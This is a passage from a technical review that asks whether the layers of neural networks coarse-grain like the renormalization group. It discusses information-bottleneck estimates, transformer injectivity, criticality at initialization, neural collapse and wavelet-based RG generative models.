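The true information is infinite in all three cases. As training increases the weights, the binned estimate goes up and then down. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its binned estimate keeps growing.

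Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the bins measure clustering. When a layer moves inputs of the same class close together, those inputs begin to share bins and the estimate falls. But tight clusters were not necessary for good performance. With a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the units mostly stayed away from the ends of the tanh range and the compression disappeared, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty.

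Binning also fails in larger networks. Goldfeld and colleagues applied it to a convolutional network for MNIST with only two bins per unit. Nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own combination of bins, in every layer and throughout training, because with so many units even a crude description of each is enough to identify the image.

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, instead measured the KL divergence between the distributions at the input and at each later layer. It rose with depth and then levelled off, as it did over successive decimations of the Ising model. However, these networks had random weights, so the resemblance does not come from learning. The curves also showed no visible change at either system's critical point, the feature that matters most in RG.

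### Classifying without discarding anything

If exact mutual information can't show that ordinary networks discard detail, one can still ask whether they need to. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier whose layers can't discard anything. It splits its variables into two halves, a and b, and each step computes

a′ = b, b′ = a + F(b),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. To undo the step, set b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(a′). F itself doesn't need an inverse. With F(b) = b², for example, the pair (3, 2) becomes (2, 7), and 7 − 2² recovers the 3. To reduce the resolution, the network moves the four values in each 2 × 2 patch into four separate channels at one position, so it forms blocks but keeps everything in them.

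Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first pads its input with zeros to make the layers wider, and the second keeps the number of variables constant.

| Network | Invertible before the final classification stage | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wider | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
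| i-RevNet, constant size | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The version that matched the ordinary network needed about seven times as many parameters, and the version of similar size was two percentage points worse. Still, a network can classify photographs well while retaining the whole image at every layer until the end, when it averages over positions and reduces the result to 1,000 class scores.

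Until then, its layers rearrange the information to make the class easier to read off. They also shrink some differences much more than others. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final representation responds to small changes in an image. Of the 150,528 independent directions in which an image can change, about 10,000 account for 97% of the total squared response. An exact inverse can still recover changes in the other directions, but a little noise would hide many of them. In this weaker sense, a reversible network can coarse-grain by shrinking detail instead of deleting it. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' training, its training does not require it to move that detail into a separate remainder.

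Ordinary residual connections make losing information less likely but don't rule it out. A layer that computes x + F(x) merges two inputs x and x′ only if F(x′) − F(x) = x − x′, which means the update exactly cancels their difference. This can't happen if F always changes by less than its input does. Standard training doesn't enforce that condition, and a layer that learned F(x) = −x would map every input to zero.

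*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for transformers: different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The result covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. It assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

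1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
2. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore avoid a collision with probability 1.
3. Gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region with positive volume into a set with none. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

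Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Their algorithm recovered every 20-token test prompt exactly from the vectors at all positions in one layer of GPT-2 Small. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the resulting vector matches the given one.

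The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds at most 65,536 bits, and each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can contribute about 17, so the vector cannot distinguish all possible sequences longer than about 3,900 tokens. With coarser rounding, collisions, in which different prompts produce the same vector, start at shorter lengths. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with eight-bit activations, but a modest number with four-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. At normal precision and moderate lengths, each layer of a transformer holds essentially the whole prompt, so if the layers coarse-grain, they must do so in a sense that exact mutual information does not capture.

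### Adding noise

One remedy is to add noise, so that small differences no longer count. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of the network from noise that researchers add only when measuring. In the second case, the measured information depends on an arbitrary choice of noise. Suppose one linear unit multiplies its input by 1, while another multiplies it by 10 and the next layer divides that output by 10. The two networks compute the same function. But if the input and the measurement noise both have variance 1, the first unit carries 0.5 bits about the input and the second carries 3.3 bits.

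Goldfeld and colleagues therefore trained networks with random noise added to every hidden unit. Their MNIST network made 50 errors on 10,000 images without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, and about 2,200 with a noise level of 0.5.

The noise level can even reverse the trend. In one of their examples, a single tanh unit learns to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. With little noise, the unit first spreads the four inputs apart, so its output can carry up to 2 bits of information about the input. It then pushes the three inputs in the same class together, which would reduce the information to 0.81 bits if they merged completely. With more noise, those three are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate.

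Estimation also requires many samples. For the 12-input network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples to keep the error below about 1.2 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the result. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units, which rules out this estimator for large models.

Measuring information about different parts of the input separately can also reveal selection that the task requires but the total does not show. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not, and calculated the information about each group, with noise added for the measurement. Total information about the input showed no compression phase, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the other 30 increased. Measuring information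 about distant parts of the input separately would similarly show whether a layer favours them.

### Information that a decoder can use

Another remedy is to count only what a limited decoder can extract. Xu and colleagues defined such a quantity in 2020, called V-information, where V is the set of decoders allowed. For a layer T and a label Y, it is

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Here H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that any decoder in V can achieve from T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest any of them can achieve without T. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T) is the ordinary mutual information between T and Y.

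V-information can increase from layer to layer because the data-processing inequality does not apply to it. In the parity task with k = 4, the raw bits determine the label, but a linear decoder can extract no information about it from them. Once a layer has computed the parity, the same decoder can extract a full bit. This increase reflects the network's progress, which ordinary mutual information does not capture. But V-information misses progress that the chosen decoder cannot use. With a linear decoder, it is still zero at the intermediate layer that holds two pair parities, although half the work is done.

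Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from each layer's output, and compare its accuracy across layers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio found that the accuracy of linear probes on image networks rises with depth. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, since a strong probe may learn the task itself and a weak one may miss information the layer contains. If each layer's output uniquely determines the input, an ideal probe with unlimited data predicts the label equally well from every layer, so any ranking of the layers depends on the probe's limits.

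Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, used linear decoders to measure how much of their input convolutional layers retain. For each layer of nine networks trained on ImageNet, they tried to reconstruct the patch of input that the filters cover at one position from the layer's output at that position. Their score, R², is the fraction of the patch's variance that the reconstruction recovers. Among layers whose filters span more than one position, the score fell with depth in seven of the nine networks, starting close to 1 and ending between 0.1 and 0.4.

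The width of the layers explains much of this apparent progressive coarse-graining. Recoverability depended more consistently on how many directions the patches vary in, relative to the number of output channels, than on depth. In ResNet50, the layers that expand the number of channels at each position scored about 1.0 at every depth. Compared with random weights, training raised recoverability in some networks and lowered it in others.

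A layer may keep information about a patch even when the score for that patch is low. A 3 × 3 filter bank with equal numbers of input and output channels compresses each patch ninefold. But the patches overlap, and if the filters move one position at a time, the layer produces as many numbers as it receives. Information missing from one position may be available from its neighbours. R² also gives more weight to directions with high variance, which may not be the ones that matter for the task.

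### Compression in language models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the information plane to large language models. Their estimator scales each hidden vector to length 1, compares it with a set of random directions and assigns it mostly to the closest ones. It then measures how much information these assignments carry about the current token (the input) and the next token (the output). Conklin and colleagues also repeated the measurement with short sequences of tokens instead of single tokens.

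They followed the OLMo2 family of models through training, using its public checkpoints. In the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, information about the output rose first, and information about the input then fell as the prediction error levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then lost little information about the input. Across 47 open-weight models, the ratio of output information to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while output information alone had almost no correlation with it.

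These results do not contradict the injectivity theorem. The estimator ignores small differences in direction, so it can show compression while the exact vectors still identify the prompt. As in the earlier experiments with bins, a fall in the estimate probably reflects clustering. Conklin and colleagues describe the larger models as approaching optimal compression, using a ratio of 1 as the benchmark, but they note that the true bottleneck limit may be stricter, in which case no encoder could reach that ratio.

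Conklin and colleagues' breakdown by context is more informative about RG. Most of the information in the models concerned sequences of one to four tokens. A buffer of a few tokens would exclude nearly all of that, so RSMI would leave out most of what these models represent. Better models had a larger share of information about context and a smaller share about the current token, but Conklin and colleagues could measure only short contexts because longer sequences recur too rarely in the data for reliable estimates.

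Conklin and colleagues averaged over all layers, so their figures do not show what each layer keeps. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares layers and reports that many language models develop a bottleneck in the middle, where the representations are most compressed. The middle layers also often gave good results on other tasks. If the later layers expand the representations again, the compression must be a change in how the vectors are arranged rather than a loss of exact information about the prompt, which later layers could not recover. A sequence of RG steps does not compress and then expand, because each step starts from what the previous one kept.

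### Present, usable and used

Information can be present in a layer without being easy to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that because the map from input text to hidden states is injective, only one input is the correct answer, but computing it efficiently is difficult. So when a probe fails on a transformer, the information is probably there in a form that the probe can't extract.

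Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on the model's predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) compares what can be recovered from a hidden vector h with the directions that matter for prediction, using the Fisher information matrix

F = E[∇ log p(y|h) ∇ log p(y|h)ᵀ],

where p(y|h) is the predicted probability of token y, the gradient is taken with respect to h, and the average is over the model's own predictions. F is large in directions where a small change in h alters the prediction and zero in directions where it does not. Suppose that h has two components, a and b, and that the model predicts "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3a)). At a = 0, F is 2.25 in the direction of a and 0 in the direction of b. If b records whether the prompt was in French, a probe can detect the language perfectly, but the model does not use it for this prediction.

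The matrix covers only small changes and one prediction, so larger interventions are needed to establish what a model uses. In a transformer, later positions can also read the same hidden vector through attention. The language might not affect the next token but could affect one a hundred tokens later. Conklin and colleagues point out that training sends error signals back from all the tokens that follow, so the relevance variable for a hidden vector includes distant later tokens as well as the next one. Training therefore somewhat favors keeping long-range information.

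## Do successive layers approach a fixed point?

RG's predictions are strongest near a fixed point, where the growth rates of small perturbations determine which properties matter at large scales. If the layers of a network approached a fixed point, the same reasoning might let us predict what deep layers keep without measuring those layers.

### What the argument needs

Fixed-point reasoning needs the same map at every step, with its input and output in the same space and a rule for rescaling. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation to that map gives each kind of perturbation a constant growth factor.

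A trained feedforward network usually has different weights in each layer, so a signal's growth in one layer is a poor guide to whether it survives later layers. Suppose one layer doubles a signal a and halves a signal b, and the next layer halves a and doubles b. Each layer amplifies one signal, but after both layers the two signals are back to their original sizes. Repeating one map does not guarantee an RG flow either, since an RBM's reconstruction cycle repeats one map without removing any variables.

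Layers also often differ in width, and a vector of 256 numbers can't equal a vector of 64. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories*, start from the fact that one can reorder the units of any hidden layer without changing what the network computes, as long as one reorders the weights on both sides to match. Unit 5 of one layer therefore has no special relation to unit 5 of the next, and the question of whether two layers hold the same vector has no definite answer, even when their widths are equal. Comparing layers requires quantities that don't depend on the order of their units, such as the angle between the vectors of two inputs. Residual connections remove this ambiguity because they add each unit's value to the unit with the same number in the next layer.

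A plain feedforward layer also has no lattice spacing to rescale. Many networks normalize their vectors to a standard size, which resembles how physicists rescale the strength of a field, but this does not rescale spatial distances.

Lee, Lee and Yi (2024), in *Dynamic neuron approach to deep neural networks*, get around the differences between layers by averaging over the weights. They assume that long, noisy training leaves the weights in a Boltzmann distribution, with the training error as the energy. They then treat each unit's value h as a variable in its own right and add a penalty for each layer m,

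(h_(m+1) − σ(W_m h_m + b_m))²,

where σ is the layer's nonlinear function. A large penalty forces the values to obey the network's equations. The resulting energy couples only adjacent layers and has the same form at every depth except the two ends, so Lee and colleagues can remove layers as decimation removes spins. Their worked example has one unit per layer and a single training example, and they acknowledge that it may be far from real networks. The symmetry between layers also belongs to the distribution over all possible weights, while any particular trained network still has its own weights in each layer.

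### Order and chaos in random networks

A wide network with random, untrained weights comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its weights differ between layers, but they can have the same statistics in every layer, and summing over many units averages out the differences.

Roberts and Yaida draw each bias from a normal distribution with variance C_b, and each weight from one with variance C_W divided by the width of the layer below. This division keeps a unit's value from growing merely because it has more inputs. It serves as a rescaling rule and makes layers of different widths comparable. For two inputs α and β, the kernel K_αβ is the average of z_α z_β over a layer's units, where z is a unit's value before the nonlinearity. At infinite width, the next layer's kernel is

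K′_αβ = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z_α) σ(z_β)⟩.

The average is over normally distributed z_α and z_β with covariances given by the current kernel. This defines a map from kernels to kernels, and the same map applies at every layer.

Roberts and Yaida, whose book grew out of work with Boris Hanin, call the result "representation group flow", which has the same initials as renormalization group flow. They sum over the units of all the earlier layers to obtain the distribution of the last layer, as a physicist sums over short wavelengths. But an Ising flow describes a probability distribution over configurations of the system, whereas here the inputs are fixed and the probabilities come from drawing the weights. The flow therefore describes how a typical untrained network responds to given inputs and contains no statistics of the data.

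Near a fixed point of this map, each layer multiplies a small difference in squared length between two nearby inputs' vectors by a factor χ∥, and the squared distance between two nearby vectors of equal length by χ⊥. Nearby inputs converge if χ⊥ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). In the ordered phase, the squared distance decays with depth over a correlation length of −1/ln χ⊥ layers, the same form as in the Ising chain with χ⊥ in place of tanh K. This length is about 9 layers for χ⊥ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ⊥ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the phase boundary, χ⊥ = 1.

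Deep networks learn poorly in either phase, because the ordered phase damps the differences between inputs and the chaotic phase obscures them with noise. *The edge of chaos* (Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) cites earlier work in which networks that started at the boundary between the phases could be trained at much greater depths than others.

Roberts and Yaida call an initialization critical when both factors equal 1. For ReLU, both factors are C_W/2, so the critical choice is C_W = 2 with C_b = 0, which practitioners call Kaiming initialization. A small error in C_W compounds with depth. After 50 layers, the squared size of the vectors falls to about 0.5% of its original value with C_W = 1.8 and grows 117-fold with C_W = 2.2. The critical choice for tanh is C_W = 1, and some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, have no critical initialization.

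Nonlinear functions fall into universality classes. Tanh and sine belong to one class, in which the kernel of a critical network shrinks towards zero as a power of depth. ReLU belongs to another, in which the size of each vector stays constant. This is a real parallel with RG, since many details of the nonlinear function stop mattering in deep layers.

However, the flow does not select features of the input. The kernel depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them. A small change confined to one corner of an image therefore grows or shrinks at the same rate as an equally large change spread over the whole image, provided neither alters the image's overall length. In an Ising flow, by contrast, different operators grow or shrink at different rates.

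### Where a wide ReLU network ends up

A critical ReLU network preserves the length of each vector but not the angle ψ between two of them. For vectors of equal length, with correlation c = cos ψ, Roberts and Yaida derive a recursion that for ReLU reduces to

c′ = (1/π) [sin ψ + (π − ψ) cos ψ].

Take two uncorrelated inputs, so that ψ is 90 degrees. In a given unit, z_α and z_β are then independent, and we can set their variance to 1. ReLU turns each into a non-negative number with an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The average product of the two outputs is therefore 0.16, and the average square of either is 0.5. The new correlation is the ratio, 1/π or about 0.32. Repeating the step gives:

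| Layers | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.32 | 71° |
| 2 | 0.49 | 60° |
| 3 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 10 | 0.87 | 29° |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° |

Two exactly opposite inputs become uncorrelated after one layer and then follow the same sequence. For any two inputs that start in different directions, the angle eventually shrinks as 3π divided by the number of layers, and the correlation tends to 1. Changing C_W doesn't prevent this, because without biases it rescales both vectors equally without changing the angle between them.

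The fixed point of a critical ReLU network erases the differences between inputs, including any difference between a cat and a car. In the linear approximation, a small angle between two inputs is marginal, with a factor of exactly 1, and it shrinks only when the next correction is included. The network erases differences slowly enough for training to work at moderate depth, but its fixed point is not a useful summary of the data.

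Real networks have finite width, which makes their units interact. Roberts and Yaida find that these interactions grow with depth and therefore call them relevant. They also find that the strength of the interactions depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is 0.01 for ten layers of 1,000 units and 1 for a hundred layers of 100 units. For networks of the second shape, the infinite-width recursion no longer reliably predicts what any one random network does.

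Grosvenor and Jefferson asked whether finite width also shifts the boundary between order and chaos. They derived a field theory from the equation that governs the network and calculated corrections to the correlation length. One correction remains even at infinite width, and another is proportional to depth divided by width. To their surprise, the correlation length changed but the critical point did not. They advise scepticism about this result because their expansion breaks down at the critical point.

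Their theory also assumes that every layer has the same weights. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan call this correct for recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, but unrealistic for feedforward ones, so they draw each layer's weights independently. Averaging over the weights then couples only adjacent layers, whereas in the earlier theory it also coupled distant ones. The new theory still covers only untrained networks.

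### What relative entropy misses

Erdmenger and colleagues hoped that relative entropy (the KL divergence) would give a different way to characterize how far information travels through a network. It rose to a plateau, but this rise did not reveal the phase transition in either the magnet or the networks.

The Ising chain suggests why. Their measure compares the original distribution with one in which the kept spins have their original statistics and each removed spin is independently up or down with equal probability. In bits, it equals the number of removed spins minus their entropy given the kept spins. For K = 1, it is 0.34 bits per original spin after one decimation, 0.45 after two and 0.47 after three. With further decimations, it approaches 1 bit minus the original chain's entropy per spin.

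The plateau measures how far the original system was from complete randomness. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the entropy per spin changes continuously through the transition, so a plateau determined by it does not jump there. The rise to the plateau shows that successive steps have removed structure, as they would in either phase.

Erdmenger and colleagues also argue that the formal analogy with RG can't by itself explain learning. Summing out variables determines the new couplings completely, while training keeps changing a network's weights.

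### A theorem about optimal features

Fuzhou Gong and Zigeng Xia make a much stronger claim, that the features of an optimally trained network have the same parameters as the RG fixed point of the data. Their flow runs over training time instead of depth.

Gong and Xia's argument is easier to follow in its earlier version, *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022). They feed configurations of an Ising chain into a fully connected network and assume that its optimal weights and biases are all zero. Every output is then ½ regardless of the input, so the trained network retains no information about the chain.

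They next define a coupling J for the outputs. They write a partition function in which J multiplies the products of neighbouring outputs, include an adjustable term g(t) that depends on the training time t, and require the result to equal the partition function of the original chain. They prove that J tends to 0, its value at the chain's disordered fixed point, but this limit depends on their choice of g(t). With M outputs, all equal to ½, the products add up to M/4. Choosing g(t) so that its final contribution to the logarithm of the partition function is smaller by M/4 makes J tend to 1 for the same network.

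Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, extend the result to continuous data with the distribution

p(x) ∝ exp(−θ₁|x|² − θ₂|x|⁴ − … − θ_R|x|^(2R)),

where the θ's are positive parameters. All directions of x are equally likely, and only its length has a distribution to learn. Such data have no classes and no notion of which variables are neighbours.

The RG step that Gong and Xia apply to these data removes no variables. It multiplies x by a constant, which turns each θ_r into θ_r cʳ for some number c. With c = 4, for example, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0.1 become 2 and 1.6, which describe the same distribution in units twice as long. Gong and Xia also require the partition function to stay the same. For N variables, the change of units multiplies it by c^(−N/2), so c must be 1 and every set of parameters is a fixed point.

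For the network's features, the paper writes an energy of the same form with parameters θ̃_r, and concludes that these converge to the fixed-point values θ*_r. The θ̃_r again come from matching partition functions with an adjustable g(t), and in the proof g(t) contains the fixed-point values themselves, so the two sets of parameters were not estimated independently and then found to agree. If there is only one parameter, putting another positive number into g(t) makes θ̃₁ converge to that number.

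With several parameters, the matching condition gives only one equation, so Gong and Xia also assume that the features' connected correlation functions are the same at the end of training as at the start. Under their definition of these functions, different parameters always give different correlations, so the assumption already implies that the final parameters equal the initial ones.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that a weighted sum of the θ̃'s converges, but the conclusion that each one converges doesn't follow, because two parameters could oscillate in opposite directions while their weighted sum stays constant.

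Gong and Xia's conclusion does not depend on the network's structure, which they present as a strength. This independence also means that depth plays no role in the theorem, so the theorem can't explain what successive layers do.

### Regular progress towards the labels

Measurements on trained networks provide better evidence of regularity across layers. In 2023, Hangfeng He and Weijie Su measured how well each layer of an image classifier separates the classes, using

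D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺).

Here S_w is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their class averages, S_b is the covariance matrix of the class averages themselves, and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. A small D means tight, well-separated classes. In trained networks, each layer multiplied D by roughly the same factor ρ < 1, so D after ℓ layers was close to ρ^ℓ times its initial value.

He and Su reported a similar law for language models in 2024. They used linear regression to predict the next token from each layer's vectors and measured the fraction of variation left unexplained. This fraction also fell by a nearly constant factor per layer, in transformers and in newer architectures such as Mamba.

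A linearized flow near a fixed point would produce a constant factor per step. D is also a sensible quantity to compare across layers, since it does not change if we reorder a layer's units, rotate its vectors or multiply them all by a constant. But for the same reason, a steady fall in D doesn't show that the vectors are converging. Each layer could rotate them to new positions while tightening the classes by the same factor.

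*Layer by Layer* found mid-depth compression in many language models, which suggests that their vectors are not simply settling towards a stable fixed point. He and Su's measure can still fall steadily in such a model because it tracks only next-token prediction.

Neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020, shows how strongly the labels can shape the final representation. They kept training classifiers that had already fitted every training example. In the last layer before the output, each class's vectors gathered around a single point. The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and equally far apart, and the cosine of the angle between any two of C classes approached −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes.

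The same geometry appeared for different image collections, which resembles universality, but the convergence happens over training time in one layer and can be explained without scale. In 2021, Cong Fang, Hangfeng He and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which the optimizer can place the last-layer vectors freely, subject to a limit on their size. When the classes are equally large, the best arrangement is again the symmetrical one, even though the problem contains no images. The geometry can therefore follow from the labels and the training objective alone.

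The constant rate per layer may have a similar explanation. Any successful classifier has to end with a small D. If D must fall from 10 to 0.1 by the same factor ρ at each layer, ρ is 0.32 for a network with four layers and 0.79 for one with twenty. Equal factors also make the final D less sensitive to errors. Suppose two layers must reduce D to a tenth of its initial value, and each layer's factor turns out 0.05 too high. D ends at 0.13 of its initial value if the intended factors were both 0.32, and at 0.16 if one layer was meant to make the whole reduction.

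One could reply that ρ depends on depth because each layer of a deeper network makes a smaller change of scale. An RG factor also depends on the size of the step, but the ratio between the logarithms of two factors for the same step does not. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a step with b = 2 multiplies a weak magnetic field by 3.7 and a small temperature deviation by 2. With b = 3, the factors are 7.8 and 3, and in both cases the logarithm of the first is 1.875 times that of the second. If a network's layers were near a fixed point, several independently measured quantities should change at rates whose ratios are the same in shallower and deeper versions. He and Su's laws each concern a single quantity, so they can't provide this evidence.

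Training on randomly shuffled labels would provide another control. A network that memorizes these labels must still end with well-separated classes on its training data, even though the classes have no common features to extract. If D also fell at a constant rate in this network, the regularity would come from fitting labels, not from anything the layers had found in the images.

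## What locality and a length scale contribute

RG uses distances on a magnet's lattice at every step. The inputs and hidden units of a network may have no comparable measure of distance. We can see what would then be missing by removing distance from each part of the procedure in turn.

Locality first determines which spins to group. Suppose we coarse-grain an Ising chain by pairing each spin with a randomly chosen one instead of its neighbour. The two spins in a pair are usually far apart and almost independent, so their majority vote carries little information about the surroundings of either. Each spin still interacts with its own two neighbours, which now belong to other pairs, so every pair interacts with four others. After a second round of random pairing, each block interacts with eight others, and after a third with sixteen, so the chain soon has no simple description.

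Distance also determines what to exclude. Without it there is no buffer, and a summary can achieve a high RSMI by copying noise it shares with a neighboring spin.

Rescaling needs a unit of length. We can compare a decimated chain with the original only because we count its wider spacing as one unit. Without such a rule, a fixed point has no meaning. Greenspan and colleagues point out that quantities in a neural network have no physical units, so rescaling them would have to follow principles that nobody yet knows.

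Finally, locality keeps the description short. An image with a million pixels has about 500 billion pairs of pixels, but if only adjacent pixels interact, only 2 million pairs matter. If the interaction is also the same everywhere (translation symmetry), two numbers are enough, one for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs. Lin and colleagues, in a dictionary of physics and machine learning terms, match locality with sparsity and translation symmetry with convolutional networks.

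An RG step has to preserve locality for the list of couplings to stay short, and decimation of the square lattice doesn't preserve it. One can delete the resulting long-range couplings by hand, but Greenspan and colleagues note that the shortened description no longer reproduces observable quantities exactly. They also give an example in which locality depends on the choice of variables. The critical two-dimensional Ising model has an equivalent description in terms of particles called fermions, and a smoothing step that is local for the fermions becomes non-local when translated back into spins.

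### Natural images

Photographs are the most favourable case outside physics. An image is a sum of waves, and its power spectrum gives their strength at each wavenumber k, where a small k means a long wave. Masuki and Ashida (2025) report in *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows* that the power spectra of natural images and protein structures fall approximately as k⁻². In two dimensions, the number of waves between k and 2k grows as k², so with this spectrum every doubling of k contributes the same variance. No scale stands out, much as in a two-dimensional critical magnet, whose spectrum falls as k^(−1.75).

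Images also have an approximate translation symmetry. An edge or a patch of grass looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right, although skies tend to be at the top and faces near the centre.

However, a power spectrum describes only the correlations between pairs of pixels. A Gaussian random field with the same spectrum looks like clouds and contains no objects, so the k⁻² law does not show that photographs behave like a critical magnet in other respects.

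### Wavelet renormalization

*Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group* (Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues, 2022) turns RG into a method for learning a probability distribution from example images. It relies on wavelets, which split an image into a coarser image and the details needed to restore the original. Take a 2 × 2 patch with 9 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 3 in the bottom row. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, replaces these with a coarse value of 12, which is half their sum, and three details, which are half the differences between the columns (2), the rows (4) and the diagonals (0).

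Let φ₀ be the original image, φⱼ the coarse image after j such steps, and wⱼ the details removed at step j. The probability of the image is then, up to a constant,

p(φ₀) ∝ p(φ_J) p(w_J|φ_J) … p(w₁|φ₁).

Ordinary RG sums over the details and follows the distribution of φⱼ. Marchand and colleagues instead model the details given the coarse image:

1. Split every training image repeatedly, until only one or a few coarse pixels remain.
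2. At each scale, divide the details by a constant that gives them a standard variance. For a k⁻² spectrum, this cancels a fourfold increase in variance per step.
3. Fit an energy function for the details given the coarse image. It contains products of nearby details at the same or the next scale, and a function of each pixel value.
4. To generate a new image, draw the coarsest pixels, draw details for them, combine the two into a finer image, and repeat.

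The method works near a critical point because the details have only short-range correlations there, even though the image has long-range ones. Marchand and colleagues prove a version of this for fields with a power-law spectrum. If the wavelet filter is smooth enough, the eigenvalues of the details' covariance lie between two positive bounds that are the same at every scale. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, k varies by a factor of 512 along one axis, so a k⁻² spectrum varies by a factor of about 260,000 over that range, but only by a factor of 4 over a single doubling of k. For the complete fitting procedure, they offer an argument and numerical evidence but no proof.

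Some groupings are poor even when the geometry is known. Kadanoff's block averages correspond to the Haar wavelet, whose sharp edges prevent it from describing the fixed point of a Gaussian field. Marchand and colleagues used smoother Daubechies wavelets.

They tested the method on φ⁴ theory with 32 × 32 lattices and 10,000 samples at each of four couplings. At the critical coupling, the energy function they recovered nearly matched the true one. The part of it that depends on single pixel values kept its double-well shape over many intermediate scales, as it should near a fixed point. In the disordered phase, this part became a single well at large scales. At the critical point, the time an ordinary simulation needs to produce an independent sample grows roughly as the square of the lattice width, but the time needed for the wavelet details did not grow.

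A harder test used simulated maps of weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by dark matter. Nobody knew the energy function in advance, and gravity acts over long distances. The generated maps reproduced the distribution of pixel values, including rare bright peaks. When Marchand and colleagues combined the fitted pieces into one energy function for the finest scale, they needed a separate term for every scale. Sampling directly from that function produced spurious clusters two or three pixels wide, and a tiny change to one term removed them. The scale-by-scale description is much less sensitive to small errors than the combined function.

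### From physical fields to photographs

Marchand and colleagues did not test photographs, but *Wavelet Score-Based Generative Modeling* (2022) applies the same factorization to image generation, with the same number of steps at each scale. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested locality more directly by modelling photographs of faces. Their model needed only a neighbourhood of fixed size to predict each wavelet detail, however large the image was. It had to model only the coarsest image as a whole.

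Masuki and Ashida (2026), in *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling*, study a generator that creates long waves first and short waves later, computing each part of the image from a surrounding patch. They prove that the patch must widen in proportion to the length scale at which the generator is working, so near the start it would have to cover the whole image. Rescaling to a coarser grid cancels this growth, and the patch's width in grid units then grows only as the logarithm of the image width. The proof assumes that interactions remain approximately local as the flow proceeds.

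This generator produced much more coherent faces at 64 × 64 pixels than a local generator without RG. At 256 × 256 it still did better, but separate parts of a face did not always fit together, possibly because some long-range dependencies involve fine detail. For example, the two eyes should match in colour, but a very coarse image doesn't show their colour.

### Why convolution and pooling suit images

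Convolutional layers suit images because their small windows match the locality of the data and their shared weights match its translation symmetry. Pooling, which thins out the grid, resembles the change of lattice spacing in RG. Li and Wang (2018) explain in *Neural Network Renormalization Group* how this thinning reduces the depth a network needs. If every layer connects only nearby variables on a grid of constant size, the region that can influence a variable grows by a fixed amount per layer, so the depth needed at a critical point is proportional to the width of the system. If each layer also halves the grid, the region doubles with each layer, and the depth needed grows only as the logarithm of the width. A lattice 1,024 sites wide then needs ten halvings instead of hundreds of layers.

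Locality in the data must also suit the task. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, analyse a network that merges adjacent blocks in pairs and passes R numbers up from each block. They use an entropy from quantum physics to measure how strongly a block and the rest of the input depend on each other in data weighted by the label. If this dependence is well above ln R for any block, the network can't be accurate, because R numbers are too few to pass on the information required by the rest of the calculation. If it is low enough for every block, some choice of weights makes the network accurate.

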